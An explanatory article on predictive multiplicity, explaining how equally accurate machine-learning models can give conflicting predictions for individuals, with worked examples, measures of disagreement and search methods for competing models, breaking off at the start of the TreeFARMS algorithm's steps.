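# Reporting and resolving disagreement between equally accurate models before deployment

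## How equally accurate models come to disagree about individuals

A lender can usually build several models to predict which applicants will default on a loan, and some of them will be equally accurate. One of these may reject an applicant whom another would accept. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models with nearly equal overall performance give conflicting predictions for some individuals. It arises in credit, criminal justice, hiring and medicine. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses the example of a loan applicant to show why this is troubling. The lender cannot justify the rejection by citing the model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant.

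An older and broader name, the Rashomon effect, comes from Breiman (2001), who took it from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give very different accounts of one incident. Breiman ran a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

### What counts as equally accurate

A model here is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person, such as income, prior arrests or the size of a tumour, and returns a prediction. Some models return a yes or a no, while others return a risk score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off turns into a yes or a no. The developer fits the rule to past cases with recorded outcomes. The model's error rate is the share of cases in a dataset where the prediction differs from the outcome, so a model that is 75% accurate has an error rate of 25%.

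Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the term predictive multiplicity and made it precise. They start from a baseline model, h₀, which is the one the developer would deploy if nobody looked for alternatives. They then choose a tolerance, ε, which says how much worse than the baseline a model may perform and still count. Writing R(h) for the error rate of a model h, the competing models are all those in a chosen class for which

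R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

If the baseline errs on 20% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the class with an error rate of 21% or less is a competing model. Researchers also call the set of competing models the Rashomon set, the ε-level set or the set of good models. The class might be all linear classifiers, or all decision trees up to a certain size, and the amount of disagreement depends on the class the developer picks.

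Models can conflict even at ε = 0, as the example below shows. A tolerance is still useful because error rates come from a limited dataset, and a model that does slightly worse there may do better on the people it is later used on. Marx and colleagues therefore suggest setting ε so that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment, for instance by using a confidence interval around the baseline's performance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives similar advice for models that return risk scores, and lets the developer replace the error rate with any performance measure. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) requires competing models to be close on every one of several measures, each with its own tolerance.

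### Four classifiers and 100 people

Marx and colleagues give a small example that a reader can check by hand. There are 100 people, and the data hold two yes-or-no facts about each of them, x₁ and x₂. That makes four groups of 25. Everyone in a group has the same outcome, positive (+) or negative (−). The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict + when the total passes a threshold. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, and the best that any can do is to get three right. Four classifiers manage this:

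| Group (x₁, x₂), 25 people each | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − (wrong) | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − (wrong) | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + (wrong) | − | − | − |

All four models are 75% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. But any two of them disagree about 50 people, because each model gets a different group of 25 wrong. No row of the table has the same sign under all four models, so each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from some other equally accurate model.

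Later measures build on two quantities that differ in this example. Discrepancy, which is 50% here, is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model. Ambiguity, which is 100% here, is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model.

For discrepancy there is a ceiling, which Marx and colleagues prove:

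discrepancy ≤ 2 × R(h₀) + ε.

When only two predictions are possible and two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the two models' combined number of errors. The baseline's error rate is R(h₀) and the competitor's is at most R(h₀) + ε, which add up to the bound of 2R(h₀) + ε. Two models reach it when they never err on the same person, as in the table, where the tolerance is zero and the bound is 2 × 25% = 50%.

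If a baseline errs on 2% of cases and the tolerance is one point, replacing it with any one competing model can thus change at most 5% of its predictions. The limit is much higher for a baseline that errs on a third of cases, so Marx and colleagues advise measuring disagreement from the best baseline available. Real models may disagree less than the limit allows. On the COMPAS data, which cover the rearrest of criminal defendants in the United States, their best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%. With a one-point tolerance, the limit is 66.4%, but the discrepancy they found was 17%.

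Ambiguity has no such ceiling, because it counts everyone who receives a conflicting prediction from any of the competing models. It was 44% on the same COMPAS data. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove that if the class of models is unrestricted, one can always construct m models with a given error rate that together disagree about m times that share of people, up to 100%. Four models with a 25% error rate can therefore disagree about everyone, as in the table. A given dataset and model class may allow much less. Across the eight recidivism datasets that Marx and colleagues examined, ambiguity at a one-point tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

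Black and colleagues argue that greater accuracy is sure to bring models into agreement only as they approach the best predictor that the available information permits, and only if outcomes are more predictable than coin flips. Most models in use are far from that point, and developers often gain accuracy by moving to more complex models, which are more sensitive to chance events in training. Disagreement can then rise along with accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports instead that, across several medical tasks, models with higher capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. The two positions are compatible. Fewer errors reduce how much disagreement is possible, while a more variable training process brings actual disagreement closer to that maximum. A developer can learn which effect is stronger only by training alternative models and comparing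 them.

### Where the alternatives come from

At every decision in building a model, the developer could have chosen differently and ended up with a different model of similar accuracy. The smallest of these decisions is the choice of random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, but Long and colleagues point out that changing the seed can be enough to produce conflicting outputs for the same person.

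The training sample is another source of disagreement, even when the fitting procedure involves no chance. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that data collection is random, so the same procedure would have produced a different model if other people had entered the dataset. In Breiman's experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

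Models also differ because of choices that developers make more or less knowingly. Developers select features, and many different selections may be defensible. Breiman notes that 30 variables allow about 140,000 five-variable regressions, many of which generally come within 1% of the best fit. Developers process the data, by filling in missing values or merging categories, and pick a model class and its settings, such as the depth of a tree. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) adds problem formulation to these choices. Black and colleagues exclude it and take the prediction target as given. A model that predicts default and one that predicts late payment arguably solve different problems, so comparing their accuracy means little.

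*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts these choices by how deliberate they are: intentional choices, which a developer makes knowing their effect; conventional choices, which follow habit or convenience; and arbitrary choices, such as the seed. Most real choices combine these types. The distinction helps when someone later asks for a justification, because only an intentional choice comes with a reason the developer could give a rejected applicant.

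In an ovarian cancer study, more training data removed most of the disagreement caused by sampling but little of the disagreement from other sources. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of malignancy for a fixed group of 100 patients, with a 10% risk as the cut-off for recommending surgery. When they changed only the training sample, and each sample had 400 patients, on average 6% of models gave a patient a different recommendation from the majority of models. With 10,000 patients, a size they reached by generating synthetic records, the average was 1%. They then also varied the modelling method, the definitions and handling of the data, and the hospital that supplied the training cases. This made 594 scenarios and, with 100 samples for each, 59,400 models. Across these, 12% of models departed from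 the majority at the smaller sample size and 11% at the larger one.

For one patient, the middle 95% of risk estimates spanned 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the models' average performance stayed high. However, Barreñada and colleagues did not require each model to perform within a set tolerance, so some of the 59,400 may have performed too poorly to count as competing models under a strict definition. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from worse models rather than from equally accurate ones.

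Newer kinds of model also disagree in this way. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study this disagreement among large language models fine-tuned to classify tabular records.

### Uncertain outcomes and unequal error rates

Disagreement between models is different from uncertainty about the outcome, though the two are easily confused. Suppose ten models each give a patient a 50% risk. They agree completely, but the outcome is uncertain. For another patient, five models give a risk near 0% and five a risk near 100%. The average is again about 50%, but each model is confident, and the uncertainty is about which models are right. *JUCAL* (2026) draws this contrast for groups of models and notes that the two situations can call for very different decisions. Better data or a better model might settle the second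 patient's case. If the models are right about the first patient's risk, the recorded facts do not determine what will happen, so Ganesh and colleagues see little value in consulting alternative models in such cases.

Uncertainty about an outcome and disagreement between models are harder to separate once a cut-off turns scores into decisions. If every model puts a person close to 50% and the cut-off is 50%, trivial differences in score will determine which side of it each model places them on. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, built artificial data in which half of the cases lie in a region where positive and negative outcomes are evenly mixed. When they trained 10,000 decision trees, each on a fresh sample, the trees split about evenly over the cases in that region because the outcomes were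 uncertain. But conflict between models doesn't show that an outcome is uncertain. Models can also conflict where the outcome is quite predictable, as in the table of four classifiers, where the two facts settle every outcome. A standard estimate of uncertainty therefore can't reliably replace comparing models, and Frohnapfel and colleagues describe the relation between the two as a matter of ongoing research.

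Banerjee and colleagues stress that models may all give the same wrong answer, so a check for disagreement alone will miss these errors.

Whether models are equally accurate for different groups does not determine whether they agree about individuals. Suppose two models each err on 10 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men. Both are fair by the test of equal accuracy, but if they err on different people, they conflict over 40 of the 200. Two models can also fail that test by being less accurate for women than for men, yet never disagree because they make exactly the same mistakes. Long and colleagues use similar cases to show that a developer who has checked accuracy and group fairness still doesn't know how many individual predictions depend on the choice of model. Disagreement can also affect one group more than another. In one dataset on rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting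 predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

### The parties and the decision before deployment

A system's provider is the organisation that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The European Union's AI Act uses these terms. One organisation can be both, such as a bank that builds its own credit model. An auditor examines the system from outside, sometimes on behalf of a regulator. An affected person is someone about whom the system makes or informs a decision.

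The provider, the deployer and the affected person differ in their ability to notice when models disagree. The provider has the training data and can build alternative models, but Frohnapfel and colleagues observe that the deployer may be the only one who knows which individuals the system will be used on. The affected person ordinarily sees one decision from one model, perhaps with an explanation that a competing model would contradict, and cannot find out that the answer could have been different.

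A provider or deployer that finds disagreement before the system goes into use can report it, resolve it, do both, or decide not to deploy. It can resolve the disagreement by choosing one model on another ground, such as fairness or simplicity, by combining or correcting the models, or by excluding disputed cases from automatic decisions. Marx and colleagues decline to prescribe a general method of resolution. They want developers to measure and report disagreement as routinely as test error, and to settle each case with the people it concerns.

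Scholars disagree about whether the applicant in the opening example has a grievance. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kim, who holds that no one is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. They also cite Creel and Hellman, who hold that arbitrary decisions become a problem when every lender uses the same algorithm and a rejected applicant has nowhere else to go. Barreñada and colleagues found wide disagreement about individual patients, but still think a model is worth using if it improves decisions across the population and informs the clinician's decision without dictating it. Black and colleagues take the individual's side, arguing that a developer who is free to choose among equally accurate models must justify the choice. Under all of these views, disagreement alone is not a reason to abandon a model. It matters more when the decision is serious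 and the person has no second chance elsewhere. For predicting reoffending, Marx and colleagues treat it as a possible further reason not to deploy a model at all.

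## Measures of disagreement that a report can give

A developer who has found a set of competing models, usually by retraining many times, can put their predictions in a grid with one row for each person and one column for each model. The grid may have thousands of rows and hundreds of columns, so a report has to summarize it, which loses some information. Some measures summarize the whole grid, while others summarize a single person's row.

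### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Ambiguity and discrepancy both compare the competing models with the baseline model, h₀. For n people and a set S of competing models, Marx and colleagues define them as

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ stands for the recorded facts about person i, and 1[…] is 1 if the two models give that person different predictions and 0 if they agree. The two formulas have the same parts in a different order. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single model contradicts it. Ambiguity can never be lower than discrepancy, because everyone whose prediction that single model contradicts also counts toward ambiguity.

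Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a bank replaced its model with a single competing one. Ambiguity counts everyone whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, so a single replacement may not affect all of them. Marx and colleagues still argue that all of these people should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest the result.

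The weakness of ambiguity is that it counts a person if even one model contradicts the baseline, however many others agree with it. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues fitted a linear classifier specifically to reverse the baseline's prediction. It had the same training error as the baseline and left almost all other predictions unchanged. The defendant counts towards ambiguity even if no developer would have arrived at that classifier in practice. Discrepancy depends only on the model that disagrees most with the baseline, so it doesn't show how much a typical replacement would change. It also doesn't identify the people affected.

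The recidivism study by Marx and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ on real data. It covered eight datasets from the United States, each with 5,380 to 114,522 people. The outcomes were rearrest for any offence, rearrest for a violent or drug-related offence, and failure to appear in court. Marx and colleagues balanced the numbers of positive and negative cases in each dataset, so that guessing would be right half the time, and used the linear classifier with the lowest training error as the baseline. These baselines misclassified 31.0% to 37.7% of training cases.

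The baselines' error rates were all within seven points of one another, yet ambiguity at a one-point tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, so a developer could not have inferred a model's ambiguity from its accuracy alone. On the COMPAS data for rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The competing model that changed the most predictions on the training data also changed 15.1% of predictions on cases that Marx and colleagues had held out, so the disagreement extended beyond the data used to fit the models.

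### How evenly the models split over one person

A person for whom one model in a thousand dissents is in a different position from a person over whom the models divide evenly, yet both count equally towards ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues separate them with the conflict ratio. If n₁ competing models predict a positive outcome for a person and n₀ predict a negative one, then

conflict ratio = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁).

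A person's conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The δ-ambiguity of a dataset is the share of people in it whose conflict ratio is above a threshold δ. When δ = 0, this is ordinary ambiguity.

Suppose a lender has 200 competing models, including its baseline, and two applicants. The models split 100 to 100 over applicant A and 190 to 10 over applicant B.

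| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Split of the 200 models | 100 to 100 | 190 to 10 |
| Conflict ratio | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Self-consistency (explained below) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Does some model overturn the baseline's prediction? | Yes | Yes |
| Counts towards ambiguity? | Yes | Yes |
| Counts towards δ-ambiguity at δ = 0.4? | Yes | No |

If the lender reported only ambiguity, these two applicants would look the same. At δ = 0.4, only A counts, because a ratio above 0.4 requires more than 80 of the 200 models to be in the minority.

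The conflict ratio does not show whether the baseline agrees with the majority of models. Suppose the baseline rejects applicant B. If it is one of 190 models that reject B, the decision is well supported. If it is one of only 10, then 95% of the equally accurate models would have granted the loan. The conflict ratio is 0.05 in both cases, so a report that gives someone's conflict ratio should also state whether the deployed model agrees with the majority.

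The ratio also depends on which models the developer collected. If the lender trains another 200 competing models and all of them accept applicant A, the split becomes 300 to 100, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and A no longer counts toward δ-ambiguity at δ = 0.4. Adding models can never lower ordinary ambiguity, but it can raise or lower δ-ambiguity at any higher threshold. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that an exhaustive list gives every competing model the same weight, while repeated training mostly produces models that developers would build. Neither weighting is obviously correct. Repeated training is arguably the better guide for a person who wants to know how easily the decision could have gone the other way, because ordinary training also produced the deployed model.

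Self-consistency, an older measure, uses the same counts in a different way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models from the same training procedure, each trained on a different sample of the data, give a person the same prediction. If B models split into B₀ and B₁, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

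There are B(B − 1) ways to pick one model and then another, and in 2B₀B₁ of them the two models disagree. The formula gives 1 − 20,000/39,800, or about 0.50, for applicant A and 1 − 3,800/39,800, or about 0.90, for applicant B.

Two models that predict at random still agree half the time, so the bottom of the scale is 0.5 (slightly lower when there are few models). A value of 0.7 can therefore be mistaken for fairly good agreement. With 200 models, it means a split of about 164 to 36.

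Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees, on resampled versions of the COMPAS training data. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5, which means their predictions were effectively arbitrary.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for ambiguity, because Cooper and colleagues set no tolerance. They measure how much the models from a training procedure vary when the sample changes, and a poor model counts as much as a good one. A developer interested only in equally accurate models would have to discard the poor ones before counting.

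Neither self-consistency nor the conflict ratio uses the recorded outcome, so neither can reveal an error that all the models share.

### Measures for risk scores

Many systems return a risk score, and a measure based on yes-or-no predictions can then understate or overstate disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* gives an artificial example with 400 cases and two models of almost equal performance. The models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, yet one case has a risk of 9.3% under the baseline model and 40.0% under the competing model. A doctor or a judge might act differently on those two scores. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, describe the opposite problem. A cut-off of 0.5 turns the nearly identical scores of 0.49 and 0.51 into conflicting decisions.

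The simplest measure for one person is the viable prediction range, which gives the lowest and highest scores that the competing models assign:

viable prediction range = [min over g in S of g(x), max over g in S of g(x)],

where g(x) is the score that model g gives the person. Suppose an applicant's range for the risk of default runs from 8% to 35%. If the lender rejects anyone above 20%, the applicant's fate depends on the choice of model. If the lender rejects only those above 40%, it does not. The reader can compare the range with any cut-off, including one that the lender adopts later.

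The range shows only the lowest and highest scores. If 199 models give the applicant a score of 10% and one gives 35%, the upper end is the same as it would be if the models' scores were spread evenly up to 35%. The range may also include scores that no competing model gives.

Ambiguity and discrepancy can also be calculated for scores across a whole dataset, once the developer decides how large a change matters. A person's score conflicts if it differs from the baseline's by at least that amount. (*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* calls this amount δ, which is unrelated to the δ in δ-ambiguity, a threshold on the conflict ratio.) The study used seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice, and the table gives three of its results, for a score change of at least 20 percentage points. The tolerance was 1% in training loss, which penalises inaccurate scores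 and is minimised during training.

| Risk predicted | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The apnoea data have the highest ambiguity of the three datasets and the lowest discrepancy. Almost every patient's score could move by 20 points under some competing model, but no single model moved more than 1.2% of patients' scores that far. These results would reassure a hospital that asked only how many scores a new version of the model might change by that much, but not a patient who asked how much their own score depended on the choice of model.

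Counting two models' scores as conflicting when they differ by more than a fixed amount doesn't show whether the models lead to different decisions. With a cut-off at 50%, scores of 70% and 95% count as conflicting but lead to the same decision, whereas scores of 48% and 52% lead to different decisions but don't count. A developer who knows the deployer's cut-off can also report conflicting decisions, and Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting disagreement in both scores and decisions.

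Their own measure, Rashomon capacity, condenses the spread of one person's scores into a single number:

Rashomon capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σₖ wₖ × D(hₖ(x) ‖ q).

Here hₖ(x) is the set of probabilities that model k gives to the possible outcomes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each model has a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. For any given weights, q is the set of probabilities with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' own. The calculation uses the weights that make this smallest average distance as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and it equals the number of possible outcomes if, for each outcome, some model is certain of it.

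If two models give a person risks of 30% and 70%, the weights are equal by symmetry and the centre is 50%. Each model's distance from the centre is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5), or about 0.119, so the capacity is 2^0.119, or about 1.09. For scores of 49% and 51%, the capacity is almost exactly 1. If a cut-off turns those two scores into a no and a yes before the capacity is calculated, the capacity is 2.

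Hsu and Calmon compare three models that give risks of 45%, 50% and 60% with two models that give 85% and 10%. The capacity works out at about 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the pair, so it does not simply grow with the number of models. A difference of 75 percentage points in someone's risk therefore moves the capacity only a little more than a third of the way from 1 to 2. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small when scores vary widely, and a reader who saw 1.09 for the patient with scores of 30% and 70% would probably think the models agreed.

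They also prove that a person's capacity never depends on more models than there are possible outcomes. When there are two outcomes, it depends only on the models with the lowest and highest scores, so capacity summarizes the viable prediction range in one number. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is better to report because anyone can read it. Capacity is more useful with several outcomes, such as three possible diagnoses, because a single range cannot describe the spread. If the models' decisions give a capacity of 2 out of a possible 3, the conflict is between two of the diagnoses.

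Capacity can be close to 1 for most people and high for a few, so an average over the dataset would hide the high values. Hsu and Calmon therefore report the average capacity of the 1% and the 5% of people with the highest values.

### Group differences depend on the measure

A report can give any of these measures separately for each demographic group. On the COMPAS data for violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. Marx and colleagues describe this gap as a larger burden of multiplicity on African-Americans, because the predictions for a larger share of them depend on which model the developer picks.

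Other work on COMPAS found different results. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reported ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics in scores for the risk of rearrest, using the same 20-point change and 1% tolerance as the table above. Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in self-consistency between racial groups. When both groups are ranked from least to most consistent and compared rank by rank, the average gap is 0.007. On Adult, an income dataset, the same comparison between men and women gave 0.127, with more arbitrary predictions for men.

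The three COMPAS results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The violent-crime result concerns a different outcome from the score study. Ambiguity includes people whose prediction only a specially fitted model would reverse, while self-consistency reflects how often ordinary retraining changes the prediction. The model classes also differ. In the COMPAS results they broke down by race, Cooper and colleagues divided defendants only into white and non-white, and such a broad grouping could hide a figure as extreme as the one for Hispanics. A provider who reports that disagreement falls equally on all groups should therefore name the measure, the outcome and the groups, because the claim could be true under one measure and false under another.

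Disagreement can also concentrate on people who are unusual in ways that no demographic category captures. In the score study, among cases whose recorded facts matched more than 20 others, fewer than 10% were ambiguous. In artificial data where a majority and a minority followed different patterns, ambiguity was higher in the minority because the models had to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other.

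### Combining the margin with local variability

A measure from September 2026 is meant for deciding which predictions a person should check. Banerjee and colleagues take a small group of competing models, average their scores for a case, and measure how far the average is from 0.5. This distance is the ensemble margin. They then make small random changes to the numerical representation of the case and record how much each model's score moves. The average movement is the local prediction variability, and the measure is the difference between the two:

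audit score = |average score − ½| − average change in score under small changes to the input.

Suppose two cases both have an average score of 0.80, which gives a margin of 0.30. Small changes move the models' scores by 0.04 on average for the first case and by 0.20 for the second. Subtracting these amounts from the margin gives audit scores of 0.26 and 0.10. Cases below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer, so the second case is more likely to be checked. The audit score accounts for small changes because models may agree on a case that is so close to the point where their answers change that a small change could end the agreement.

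Banerjee and colleagues tested the measure on tasks that included judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For this task, they fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT from different random seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. With a single model, the audit failed to send about 40% of that model's errors for review. It missed about 25% with groups of three models and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models. With larger groups, the audit also sent more correct predictions for review.

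In most of the settings tested, the audit score followed established measures of disagreement more closely than the margin or the variability did alone. A deployer that has only a few models could use it in place of measures that need a large set. But a low audit score doesn't establish that the models disagree. If every model gives a case a steady 0.52, the margin is 0.02 and the case goes to review, although the models are unanimous. A case also goes to review if half the models give it 0 and half give it 1, which makes the margin zero. This may not matter for a reviewer's queue, but a report that presented low audit scores as evidence of conflict between models would be wrong about the unanimous case.

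Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a small group's audit score is likely to be close to the full set's, and more likely as the group grows. The proof applies when the competing models give similar scores and the full set's audit score is high. It is inconclusive in the remaining cases, where a deployer most needs guidance.

### How the tolerance changes every figure

Nearly all of these numbers depend on ε, the tolerance for counting models as competing. Raising ε adds models without removing any, so ambiguity, discrepancy, the width of the viable prediction range and Rashomon capacity either rise or stay the same. The conflict ratio and δ-ambiguity can rise or fall, since the added models may agree with the majority or the minority. Self-consistency, as Cooper and colleagues define it, does not use a tolerance, but it changes with the procedure that produces the models.

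Ambiguity can be alarmingly high even with a tiny tolerance if the model class is flexible enough. Hsu and Calmon describe 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, which permits one error. If the class contains, for every person, a model that is wrong about that person alone, ambiguity is 100%. Discrepancy from a baseline that makes no errors is only 0.1%, because each of these models changes one prediction.

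Researchers have used very different tolerances. Marx and colleagues used one percentage point for their main results, and Banerjee and colleagues used three. Frohnapfel and colleagues used ten in an experiment with decision trees that predict whether people are employed, but two for two other model classes on the same task. Their best decision tree was about 77.6% accurate, so a tree with an accuracy of only 67.6% could count as a competing model. A deployer could fairly object that nobody would choose a model ten points worse, and that an applicant has little ground for complaint when such a model disagrees with the deployed one.

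The performance measure used to define the competing models matters as well as the size of the tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that results vary considerably with this choice. Scores varied most in the apnoea data when the models had to be close in training loss, but most in the breast cancer data when they had to be close in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. A statement such as "ambiguity was 35% at a tolerance of 1%" is therefore incomplete unless it says what the 1% refers to.

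If a developer sets ε from a confidence interval, as Marx and colleagues and Hsu and Calmon suggest, ε depends on the amount of test data. If a model errs on 20% of 500 test cases, a standard 95% interval extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side. With 50,000 test cases, it extends about 0.35 points. Two developers with the same model could therefore follow the same advice and report very different levels of ambiguity. The difference is legitimate, because less data rules out fewer models, but a reader who saw only the two figures would probably conclude that one model was more arbitrary than the other.

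Marx and colleagues plot ambiguity and discrepancy against every possible tolerance ε. To compute ambiguity, they find, for each person, the most accurate model that contradicts the baseline's prediction for that person. The difference between its error rate and the baseline's is the accuracy a developer would have to give up to reverse that prediction. Someone with a difference of 0.3 percentage points counts towards ambiguity at any tolerance of 0.3 or more. The height of the ambiguity curve at ε is therefore the share of people whose prediction a developer could reverse by giving up at most ε in accuracy.

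Suppose two credit models both have an ambiguity of 20% at a one-point tolerance. The first model's ambiguity is already 18% at zero tolerance, so most of these applicants could have had the opposite decision without any loss of accuracy. The second model's ambiguity stays at 2% until the tolerance reaches 0.9 points and then climbs steeply. Most of its conflicts come from measurably less accurate models, which a slightly stricter tolerance would exclude. Reporting only the 20% figure would hide this difference. It would also let a provider choose a tolerance just below a steep rise, which is harder to do when the report includes the whole curve of ambiguity against tolerance. A provider can still mark on the curve the tolerance that its confidence interval supports.

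The threshold δ raises the same problem, so Frohnapfel and colleagues plot δ-ambiguity over a range of thresholds. If the curve drops quickly as δ rises, only a few models dissent in most conflicts. If it stays high up to 0.4, the models are almost evenly split on many people.

### Which measure answers whose question

A provider about to replace a model wants to know how many decisions could change, while an applicant wants to know about their own. The table shows which measures suit such questions.

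| Who asks | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How many predictions could change if we replaced this model with an equally accurate one? | Discrepancy |
| Provider | How much do predictions depend on the sample we trained on? | Self-consistency |
| Deployer | Is the prediction for this person firm enough to act on? | Conflict ratio, or viable prediction range if staff see scores |
| Deployer | How many contested cases should we expect? | δ-ambiguity at the threshold we will use |
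| Auditor or regulator | How many people depend on the choice of model, and in which groups? | Ambiguity by group, as a curve over ε |
| Affected person | Would other equally accurate models have decided my case differently? | Conflict ratio, with the side the deployed model is on |

A deployer with access to the competing models can calculate the conflict ratio for a new applicant before making the decision, because the ratio requires no recorded outcome. Frohnapfel and colleagues intend δ-ambiguity only for describing a dataset and a set of models, and they say that it should play no part in deciding individual cases. The same caution applies to ambiguity, because a defendant who learns that 44% of predictions depend on the choice of model still doesn't know whether their own is one of them.

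## Searching for the competing models before deployment

Developers have to find a set of competing models before they can use any of these measures. They can run an exact search, which covers every model in a chosen class, or a directed search for a single model that changes a given person's prediction while staying within the tolerance. They can also retrain the model many times under varied conditions and keep the versions that perform well enough.

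Exact search is possible only for fairly simple models. According to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), researchers can construct the full set of competing models for rule lists, rule sets and decision trees. For linear models and a few other classes, they can use existing methods to answer particular questions about the set without constructing it. Retraining works for any class but usually finds only some of the competing models.

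### Exact search over linear models

The weights of a linear classifier can change by tiny amounts, so there may be infinitely many competing models and nobody can list them. Marx and colleagues instead use an optimisation solver to find the most extreme ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls such methods enumeration-free. For discrepancy, the solver's task is to

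minimise the number of people for whom h(xᵢ) = h₀(xᵢ), subject to R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

Marx and colleagues find the competing model that agrees least often with the baseline by solving a mixed integer program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the new classifier's weights and, for each person, a variable that is 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they disagree. The agreement variables also determine the change in accuracy, because each disagreement adds an error if the baseline classified that person correctly and removes one if it didn't. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of one percentage point, a model could change 170 predictions by adding 90 errors and removing 80, because the net increase of 10 is within the tolerance.

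The solver divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group it can prove contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. If it finishes, the discrepancy is exact for that dataset across all linear classifiers, including those that no ordinary training run would produce.

### Directed search for one person

Marx and colleagues calculate ambiguity by solving a separate integer program for each person. Each program finds the most accurate model whose prediction for that person differs from the baseline's.

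A solver that runs out of time can still give a useful result. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 200 of 1,000 applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, so a competing model may make up to 210 errors. If the solver has found a model that contradicts the baseline about an applicant and makes 207 errors, the applicant counts towards ambiguity, even if a better such model exists. If it has proved that every such model makes at least 212 errors, the applicant doesn't count. But if the best such model so far makes 215 errors and the solver has proved only that none makes fewer than 204, the case is undecided, and the developer has to report ambiguity as a range.

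Marx and colleagues allowed six hours on one ordinary processor for all the ambiguity searches on each dataset. That is about five seconds per person for the COMPAS data, which had about 4,300 people in the training set, and about a quarter of a second per person for their largest dataset, which had more than 90,000. To save time, they started each search from the best suitable model that earlier searches had found.

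A lender could also run this search for one applicant who contests a rejection. The search requires the applicant's recorded facts but not the outcome, which nobody knows yet. If the solver can't handle the model class, a developer can, for example, add copies of the applicant's record with the opposite outcome to the training data, retrain, and check whether the new model changes the prediction while still performing within the tolerance. If it does, the developer has found a competing model that reverses the decision. If it doesn't, such a model may still exist.

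### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same prediction. With 20 yes-or-no features and up to four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list all the good ones. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, so a lower score is better and small trees have an advantage. The search has four steps:

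1. Find the tree with the best score and set a threshold slightly above that score, such as 5% higher.
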